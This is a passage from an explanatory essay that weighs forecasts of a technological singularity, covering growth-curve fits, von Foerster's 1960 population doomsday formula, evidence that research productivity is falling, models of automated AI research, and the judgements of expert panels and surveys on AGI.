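Jin and colleagues, a group of researchers in Beijing, try to build the replacements into the model. They treat the history of AI as several S-curves added together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

L is the cumulative total at time t, and a₀ is the starting level. Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ at which it grows fastest, and a number wᵢ that sets how slowly it unfolds. A computer program adjusts these numbers to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data.

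The main data are the cumulative numbers of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The best fit has three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024 and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. In this fit, the present wave grows fastest in 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. Counts of AI papers give similar dates. The researchers conclude from this that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

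Their model fits far better than a single exponential, with average errors of 3% against 35%. Its ten adjustable numbers make a close fit easier, but it also scores better on a standard measure that penalises extra ones. However, a very different formula, the log-periodic power law, scores almost the same on that measure, at 168.9 against 168.6 for their model, where lower is better. Researchers use this formula to study stock-market bubbles. In it, growth speeds up towards a critical date, beyond which the formula no longer applies. It fits the small early numbers less well, with average errors of 15%. Even so, the scores give little reason to prefer a formula with a plateau over one with a critical date as a description of seventy years of AI.

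The ceiling is uncertain. The data stop in 2023, before the midpoint of the third wave, so more than half of the 1,665 systems are extrapolation. When Jin and colleagues fit the third wave separately for universities, companies and collaborations between them, the midpoints are 2017, 2022 and 2021. A total can't still be speeding up in 2024 if all its parts began to slow earlier. The three ceilings also total only about 1,190. Systems from other kinds of organisation might account for the difference, but it seems more likely that the data only loosely constrain the estimates.

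The number of well-known systems also does not measure what they can do. If a few companies replaced hundreds of modest systems with a handful of extremely capable ones, the count would flatten while AI advanced faster than ever.

The model's treatment of breakthroughs is closer to Kurzweil's view than its conclusion suggests. Each earlier wave gave way to a larger one, and the third has a ceiling 26 times higher than the second. Kurzweil could accept the formula and add a fourth wave. The formula does not determine whether or when that wave would begin, so the forecast of a plateau depends on the assumption that none will begin in time to prevent it.

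### A forecast for 13 November 2026

One forecast of infinite growth is old enough to check against the outcome. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a formula for the world's population in *Science*. They predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth per person might rise with its size. They therefore tried the equation dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k), in which N is the population and a and k are constants fitted to the data. If k is close to 1, growth is roughly proportional to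 the square of the population and the curve is close to a hyperbola.

They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained k = 0.99 and

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%, which is remarkably small for a formula covering nearly two thousand years. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was never serious. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, it was von Foerster's birthday.

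For the start of 2020, the denominator is 6.87^0.99, or about 6.74, so the formula gives 179/6.74 = 26.6 billion people. The actual population was about 7.8 billion. The table compares the formula's results with rounded United Nations estimates for other years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
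| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For the start of October 2026, six weeks before the supposed date, it gives about 1.5 trillion.

Demographers objected immediately. According to Sciencing, Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues had taken the whole paper as a joke and that the theory couldn't withstand scrutiny. Von Foerster and his co-authors answered that they wanted to show that human populations don't grow like fruit fly populations, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist to explain the equations. Time magazine had already reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population. His serious purpose was to argue for birth control, and the paper called for cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

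A forecast that is badly wrong about the end can still look better than its critics for half the time it covers. Critics of this one had trouble using the population figures against it for more than thirty years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 follow-up article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the paper and its deadline. It fell behind for good around the turn of the century, which is also when *End of the world in 2026?* places the break.

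Anyone could have predicted this failure in 1960, without new population data, because biology limits how fast the human population can grow. The formula implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 5% with twenty years to go and 14% by 2020. The highest national birth rates on record are about five or six births a year for every hundred people. Even if nobody died, the population could not have grown as fast as the formula requires beyond about 2010.

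Growth slowed long before it reached that limit. *End of the world in 2026?* blames the formula's neglect of finite resources, but food production kept ahead of population, and hunger did not cause the slowdown. The Albanian fact-checking site Faktoje (2024) attributes the slowdown since the 1960s mainly to falling birth rates. Women had about five children on average in 1960 and have just over two now. Child deaths fell, more girls went to school, contraception became easier to get, and most couples chose smaller families, though China's government forced the choice on many of its citizens. Von Foerster had assumed that people who were better at cooperating would go on having as many children as nature allowed. He could not have learned from nineteen centuries of population figures that they would stop wanting to.

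## The objection that discoveries get harder to make

Growth can fall short of a forecast long before it reaches a ceiling, because each discovery may take more work than the last. Sceptics who make this objection argue that the pace of discovery depends on how hard the remaining problems are, rather than assuming out of habit that today's pace will continue. Economists have tried to measure this difficulty.

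### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but did not expect one around 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or inventing something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045.

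Their main reason was the "complexity brake", the claim that a complex system gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. In the extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find, and that explaining it takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone, because a programmer also has to know how the parts work together.

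They added that insights come irregularly. Nobody could have used a trend to predict the discovery of neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself) or long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together).

A week later Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the 2005 book. The extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) contain better points. In them, Kurzweil rejects as impossible Allen and Greaves's claim that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. For each connection, it takes 37 bits to identify one neuron among roughly 86 billion, so a complete wiring list would fill more than 400 trillion bytes. The human genome fits into about 800 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimates that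 the design information for the brain takes up only tens of millions. Since the genome contains the brain's design, he concludes that the wiring must consist mostly of repeated patterns.

That limits the length of the design, but a short design can still be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and after centuries of study nobody knows whether White can force a win.

Kurzweil answered the point about irregular insight by comparing research to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole gas very precisely. He thinks unpredictable research projects add up to a predictable trend in the same way. This works when a result depends on a great many small, independent contributions. Suppose a goal needs 3,000 small advances, and researchers make 50 a year at random times. It will take about 60 years, give or take one. If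 the goal instead needs three great insights in a row, each taking 20 years on average, the expected wait is still 60 years, but the typical error is 35 years. Chip-making looks like the first case, but Allen and Greaves thought brain science looked like the second, and Kurzweil's comparison doesn't show that they were wrong.

Kurzweil had also conceded years earlier that software improves more slowly than hardware. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that software productivity doubles about every six years, while processing power per dollar doubles every year. At those rates, hardware would improve about 18-trillion-fold between 2001 and 2045, and software productivity about 160-fold. If software determines the rate of progress, as Allen and Greaves say, his hardware trend supports the 2045 date much less.

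Another reply, that people can simulate systems they don't understand, has held up better. Cannon (2011) made it in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* with brain scanning in mind, and nobody has yet produced a working copy of a human mind that way. But engineers have since built very capable AI systems by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and they still only partly understand how those networks work. This is strong evidence against the claim that such software needs a prior scientific understanding of human cognition. The brake could still apply to AI research itself, where each improvement might take more resources than the last.

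AI Impacts thought that Allen's qualitative claims couldn't settle the question and asked for comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI. Measuring his "complexity brake" would first require specifying how it affects a growth curve.

### One equation for both sides

Let A be the stock of knowledge, or the capability of the best AI system, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the pace of growth, and the exponent r measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so doublings get slower when r is below 1 and faster when it is above 1. In the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year in every row.

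| r | Length of the first three doublings (years) | A after 19 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15, 60, 240 | 2.2 | Slower than linear |
| 0 | 10, 20, 40 | 2.9 | Linear |
| ½ | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | 3.8 | Between linear and exponential |
| 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 6.7 | Exponential |
| 1½ | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 400 | Infinite in year 20 |

A sceptic can reject the singularity without assuming that progress is linear (r = 0). With r = ½, each year still brings more progress than the year before, but after fifty years A has grown about 12-fold, compared with 148-fold under exponential growth (r = 1). The complexity brake amounts to the claim that r is below 1. Kurzweil's equations in the 2005 book start from r = 1, and von Foerster's population formula had r close to 2.

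To explain what r depends on, Ord uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is ½, doubling the number of researchers makes discovery only 41% faster. The exponent β measures "fishing out", the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find because people have already found the easy ones.

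With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so any fishing out keeps growth below exponential. Growth can stay exponential if the number of researchers keeps rising, and A's long-run growth rate is then λ/β times that of L. The number of researchers grew throughout the century of exponential growth that Kurzweil cites, so he can't infer from it that existing knowledge speeds up discovery enough to sustain that growth without separating this effect from the effect of adding researchers.

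### Counting the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure research productivity. It treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so productivity is growth divided by the effective number of researchers. It calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a lower-paid and presumably less able researcher counts for less.

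Their best example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, while the effective number of researchers working to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971, which means research productivity halved roughly every ten years.

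They found the same pattern elsewhere. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, research effort rose almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat. In medicine, life expectancy rose by about two years a decade after 1950, but by the end of the period studied, maintaining that pace took almost 16 times as much effort. At 15,000 US companies, research productivity fell by 9% a year, so the same growth would take about 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* attributes the paper's fame to this consistency across very different fields.

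Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes the conclusion that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. Research effort must therefore grow by about 5% a year just to keep growth steady. Human researchers can't supply that increase forever. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, and if that number doubled every 13 years, it would pass today's world population in less than 130 years.

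Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. For these same chips, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if one idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if one idea adds a fixed percentage, as Bloom and colleagues assume. Bloom and colleagues also changed their definition for medicine, where they counted years of life because life expectancy rises in a straight line, but they kept percentages for crop yields, which also rise in a straight line.

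Some of the numbers are also questionable. The 18-fold rise includes all the research at the main chip companies, and it shrinks to eightfold when Bloom and colleagues count only work on semiconductors. For the whole economy they use total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though hardly anyone would conclude that Italian technology got worse over that period.

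Bloom and his co-authors replied that their question was about exponential growth, so the proper unit for an idea didn't matter much. If linear growth takes ever more researchers, exponential growth must be harder still. They asked whether anybody believed that the same number of researchers, adjusted for quality, had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005, and their critics don't believe that either.

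On this point the economists have the stronger argument, at least about singularity forecasts. Kurzweil predicts exponential growth, and they measured how much work exponential growth takes. But he would expect progress within one technology to take more and more work, since he relies on new technologies to replace old ones. Nicholas Bloom himself has said that individual areas are bound to slow down, and that the question is whether enough new fields emerge to compensate. Answering that requires a measure of the whole economy, and the one Bloom and his colleagues use is poor.

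### Breakthroughs per head and per paper

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, took about 7,200 innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. By his figures, the rate peaked in 1873 and had fallen by 2005 to seven innovations per billion people per year, about the same as in 1600.

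Dividing by population hides the growth in total innovation. Seven innovations per billion people meant about four a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005, more than ten times as many. His figures suggest that innovation per head had fallen, which fits with Bloom's results, but not that total innovation had slowed.

Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary. He was right that one book's choice of events is a weak basis for a trend, though his own graph of milestones has the same weakness. An editor in 2004 also couldn't know which inventions of the 1990s would matter. The futurist John Smart added that much innovation now happens inside products, where someone compiling a list won't see it. A smartphone, for example, contains thousands of separate inventions but might get a single line in a history of technology.

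A much larger study appeared in *Nature* in 2023. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to find out whether new work was replacing older work or merely adding to it. Their index looks at later papers that cite a given paper, the works in its reference list, or both:

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older work, D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A paper that makes earlier work obsolete scores close to 1, and one that leads readers back to the earlier work scores below zero. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The average for patents fell similarly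 after 1980. But the number of highly disruptive works hardly changed, even though the total number of papers grew enormously.

If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero and the formula gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that such records, which are far more common for older papers, produced most of the apparent decline. Park and his co-authors replied that a significant decline remains when those records are excluded. Reference lists have also grown longer over the decades, which increases the chance that a later paper will cite something on the list and so lowers the score.

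The size of the decline is therefore in doubt. Even taken at face value, the study's findings show a steady number of major breakthroughs from a rapidly growing research effort. That would count against the expectation that breakthroughs double every decade, but it isn't evidence that science is producing fewer of them.

### Shrinking gains

Ideas may also get harder to find for machines. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016), an Australian AI researcher, accepts that AI will probably surpass people, which he expected within 30 or 40 years, but doubts that runaway improvement would follow. He says most AI systems improve quickly at first and then get stuck. If the first improvement adds half of a system's original intelligence, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the system can improve itself forever without exceeding double its original intelligence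 (1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on).

Whether growth reaches a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the gains are a half, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the total passes 5 after about a hundred generations and keeps rising without limit. Ord shows that even gains this small could produce infinite growth at a finite date if each generation took half as long as the one before. The earlier equation doesn't produce a ceiling for any value of r either. To get a ceiling, Walsh needs a reason for gains to shrink as quickly as in his example. The history of AI systems getting stuck on particular tasks is a fairly weak reason, because researchers have often moved on to a better method.

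Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability. In 2016 he could say that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, had not improved itself. That is no longer quite true, because researchers have since used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in a neural network, and programmers use it to write code for new AI systems.

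The philosopher David Thorstad gave the fullest statement of the sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks that a claim as extraordinary as sustained explosive growth needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it. He cites the work on falling research productivity and also points to diminishing returns from computing power, which has grown exponentially for decades while performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly.

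The objection depends partly on the choice of scale, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player 400 points stronger than another has odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in Elo points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Ord uses chess to show this, and Walsh himself makes the general point. Weather forecasting doesn't have this problem, because the useful range of a forecast has grown by about one day per decade, which is slow on any practical scale. Asking for strong evidence is reasonable when a forecast gives a date with near-certainty, but it's less persuasive as a reason to ignore a modest chance of explosive growth.

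Others base the argument on the mathematics of hard problems. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a version by Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer. Naam assumed that the work of designing a mind of intelligence N is proportional to N², and calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This contradicts his own assumptions, because the less intelligent team had already built that AI. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2, and it should do √2 times better than the team did and build a successor of 2.83. In a later post, Naam used a reader's spreadsheet that makes this more generous assumption. Growth still levels off, with intelligence running 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4.

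Gwern replies that the calculation gives every generation the same resources, whereas an AI at level 4 with four times as many computers could design a successor at level 8. He also thinks people misuse the theory of computational complexity, which usually describes how long it takes to solve the worst cases exactly. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet mathematicians have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Naam's example was predicting how proteins fold, which can be exponentially hard in some forms. Since 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of most proteins well enough for biologists to use, without solving the underlying physics exactly.

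Gwern's argument refutes the claim that hard problems must stop AI, but it doesn't show that progress will accelerate. Bloom and his colleagues studied actual research, not worst cases. The researchers they counted were free to use approximations and better computers, yet the number needed to make the same progress still rose.

### Automated researchers

Exponential growth can continue as discoveries get harder to make if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Training a scientist takes more than twenty years, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can handle. If AI systems did all the research, falling research productivity might matter much less.

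Jones's model can describe this. Suppose A now measures how efficiently AI systems use their computers, and C is the amount of computing hardware. The research force is then L = CA, because doubling efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the equation and keeping C constant gives

r = 1 + λ − β

Ord took this step from recent work by Tom Davidson and others. Growth becomes faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, which means that doubling the research force speeds up discovery by a larger factor than doubling A slows it down.

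The figures from Bloom and colleagues allow a rough estimate of β/λ, the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of what the research improves. For chips, effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.7% a year, while the chips improved by 35% a year, so the ratio is about 0.2. For the US economy, effort needs to grow by about 5% a year to sustain productivity growth of a little under 2%, so the ratio is about 3. With λ = 1, r would be 1.8 for chips and −1 for the economy. A smaller λ would bring both values closer to 1 but wouldn't move either across it.

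Sceptics cite the study against a singularity, but in its most famous example, computer chips, a singularity would therefore be possible if machines did the research. Ideas for better chips get harder to find, but slowly compared with how much chips improve. Neither ratio measures AI research, which could turn out to resemble either case. Chips also need factories, which cost more with each generation and which automated researchers can't copy. A fixed C is also a problem, because AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Doubling the number of researchers on the same machines leaves each one with half as much equipment.

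### Waiting for experiments

Adding researchers can't speed up some research. For example, a biologist has to wait for cells to divide, mice to age and patients to recover. Drug development shows how such waits can hold back a field. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. This happened even though chemists learned to test compounds far faster and the cost of reading DNA fell sharply over the same decades.

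Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three in the laboratory and seven in human trials. If AI reduced the laboratory work to one day, the drug would still take seven years, and development would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a real example of nearly this situation. The American company designed it in about two days in January 2020, and regulators authorised it in December. Almost all of the eleven months went into testing and manufacture.

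The example also supports the other side, because eleven months is far less than a vaccine usually takes. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked, companies ran stages of testing in parallel, and infections were so common that the trials gave quick results. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He accepts that experiments take time, but expects AI to choose better ones and run many at once. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so choosing better candidates could save a lot of time even if no single trial got shorter. The argument is reasonable, though Amodei's company sells AI. This approach would help least with ageing, where Kurzweil's predictions are boldest. Showing that a treatment adds twenty years to human life takes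 decades, unless doctors find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

AI research has its own waiting times. Ord calls the time it takes to complete one round of self-improvement the "generation time". Replacing the machines that print the finest circuits on chips might take decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that alone wouldn't improve it much. Ord proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, A can't become infinite at a finite date, no matter how much each round improves A.

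This objection is a strong argument against hyperbolic growth but a much weaker one against Kurzweil. If each round of improvement takes six months and makes AI 50% better, capability doubles about every ten months, slightly faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for computing in 2001.

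## The objection that the singularity is undefined and unproven

Some critics object that a singularity forecast isn't a definite claim and that its supporters have no evidence that would settle it. Scientific bodies and well-known researchers have raised this objection since at least 2008, usually adding that they think a singularity unlikely. Critics who point to ceilings or to rising research costs instead treat the forecast as a definite claim and argue that it's false.

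### What the expert panels concluded

The engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity. The opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, explains that the editors looked for contributors with relevant achievements, most of whom had neither embraced nor rejected the idea in public. The contributors included the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Robin Hanson. Vinge wrote the closing piece.

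The opening essay was less neutral. It asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's view that some people then alive would live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." It also gave reasons, such as extrapolations that readers had to take on trust and a poor grasp of neuroscience. But it accepted that machines could in principle re-create all the functions of the brain, and called this a matter of time. Koch, Tononi and Brooks were confident that a machine would one day be conscious, but doubted that anyone then alive would be able to upload their mind to a computer. Much of the issue was therefore an attack on Kurzweil's timetable and on the promise of immortality.

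Two of the articles show how little evidence either side had. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) complained that the idea is so bold that people set aside their disbelief. Vinge's essay, which Gizmodo quotes, described an experiment that finally works and transforms the world within hours. He supported this with analogies to the speed at which malicious software spreads and to the rise of humans among the other animals.

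The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US learned society, reached a more formal judgement the following year. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long-term future of AI. The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* are distinguished, but they don't include Kurzweil, Vinge or any other prominent singularity forecaster. The participants talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

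One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with radical outcomes. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity", but gave no vote, probability or date. The subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, but the interim report doesn't give those reasons. The nearest thing to one is a remark that AI scientists were open about finding their field's progress somewhat disappointing. The version reprinted in a book on the singularity, Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), was still the interim report.

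Some panellists also recommended more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to separate its possible forms. It's hard to know how much weight to give a low probability from people who say the event needs a better definition, though a person can reasonably think that every version of a vague idea is unlikely.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had thought the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

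In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces another project to the same panel: AI100, a Stanford University study meant to issue reports for a century. Peter Stone of the University of Texas led the group of 17 people, mostly AI researchers, who wrote the first report in 2016. They asked how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. They found no reason to regard AI as an imminent threat to humankind, and thought that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Their forecast stops in 2030, so it is poor evidence about 2045, though sceptics sometimes cite it against the singularity.

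### The 2025 survey

AAAI set up another panel in 2024, with 24 researchers under its president at the time, Francesca Rossi of IBM. The panel also surveyed the society's whole community. AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

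The Decoder reports that the panellists were doubtful because they thought existing systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of events that people have.

Journalists often made the result sound broader than it was. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* credited it to a panel of hundreds of researchers, confusing the 24 panellists with the 475 respondents. The 76% may not be a share of all 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies.

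The question's wording matters even more. It gave no date and didn't mention a singularity. A researcher who expected AGI by 2030 from some new method would have answered "very unlikely", and so would one who expected it in 2300 or never.

The survey also found that about 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. In July 2025, four months after the report came out, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working in ordinary language. This is some evidence against the majority view, though competition mathematics is only one kind of reasoning.

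These judgements also come from overlapping groups of people. Seven members of the 2009 panel sat on the 2025 one, and three of them (Stone, Oren Etzioni and Milind Tambe) also worked on the AI100 report. Brooks contributed to the magazine issue, to AI100 and to the 2025 panel. The agreement across seventeen years therefore comes partly from the same people repeating their views. In their chapter on ethics, the 2025 panellists add that AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future after several periods of broken promises and lost funding. Some of the scepticism may therefore be professional caution, which is sensible but tells us little about the probability of a singularity.

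### No agreed measure and no test that could fail

The word "singularity" refers to at least two different events. Eden found that some authors use it to mean the arrival of superintelligent machines, while others mean people becoming superintelligent by merging with technology. Many authors treat the first as a potential catastrophe and the second as a triumph, so two people can argue about "the singularity" without discussing the same event.

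Both versions involve superhuman intelligence, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. IQ tests compare people with other people. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score for any agent, whether human, animal or machine:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment it acts in, and V is the reward it can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. Simple environments count most, because each extra bit halves the weight. Mathematicians have proved that no program can work out K in every case, so nobody can calculate the score exactly.

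Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney go further and deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying that AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do". Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in practical judgement, and a person scores 50 and 60. Both average 55 if the skills are weighted equally, so which one ranks as more intelligent depends on how much weight each skill is given.

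A machine that outscores a person on every test is ahead however the tests are weighted. Good's definition works this way, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. People could check that one activity at a time without agreeing on an overall measure of intelligence. They would need such a measure to say that intelligence doubles every year, so the lack of one is a much stronger objection to claims about the speed of an intelligence explosion than to Good's threshold.

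A related complaint is that no result could prove the forecasters wrong. That's unfair to Vinge and Kurzweil, who gave dates. But a date is only useful if people can tell whether the event has happened, and some descriptions of the singularity make this impossible. According to The Week, Bostrom compared it to falling into a black hole, where a person crosses the point of no return without noticing any change. If the singularity is like that, two people could observe the same world and disagree about whether it had happened. Sam Altman similarly suggested on a podcast, according to Windows Central, that we might have achieved AGI already without knowing.

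Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming milestones along the way. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the world was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). He added that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out novel insights. Later evidence supports that prediction. In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reported that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its Claude model, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others had independently verified it. But the milestone tests only Altman's claim about AI's abilities, not whether a takeoff had begun in 2025, because AI could also have reached it through steady progress.

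### Prophecy and profit

Another common objection, aimed more at the forecasters than the forecast, is that the singularity resembles religious prophecy. Critics call it the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly lift the faithful into heaven. The Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* expresses suspicion of soothsayers who expect the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes, and a wish to hear, for once, a prediction for the year 2525 or 7510.

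The comparison fits Kurzweil better than most, because he expects technology to defeat ageing and hopes to benefit, but a forecaster who hopes to be saved may still be right. Neither Good nor von Neumann promised anyone eternal life. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the supposed bias in a collection of dated predictions about AI and found no sign that people tended to choose dates just before the end of their own expected lives.

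The columnist also appeals to the principle that our time is not special, and this point does bear on whether the forecast is true. It is a good reason to start with a low probability, but no more than that, because people who saw the first aeroplanes or nuclear explosions did live at unusual times and could only have known it from the evidence.

The second objection concerns commercial motives. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) noted that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers and electricity. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology companies, describes AGI as a mythology and says the US government has acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. Scientists made a similar complaint about company claims in a letter to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The cognitive scientist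 Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, says outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job.

In probability theory, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a chief executive had a 60% chance of announcing the singularity if it had arrived and a 50% chance if it hadn't. The announcement would multiply the odds by 1.2, so odds of 1 to 100 would become 1.2 to 100. An announcement from a self-interested speaker therefore gives listeners almost no reason to change their minds in either direction.

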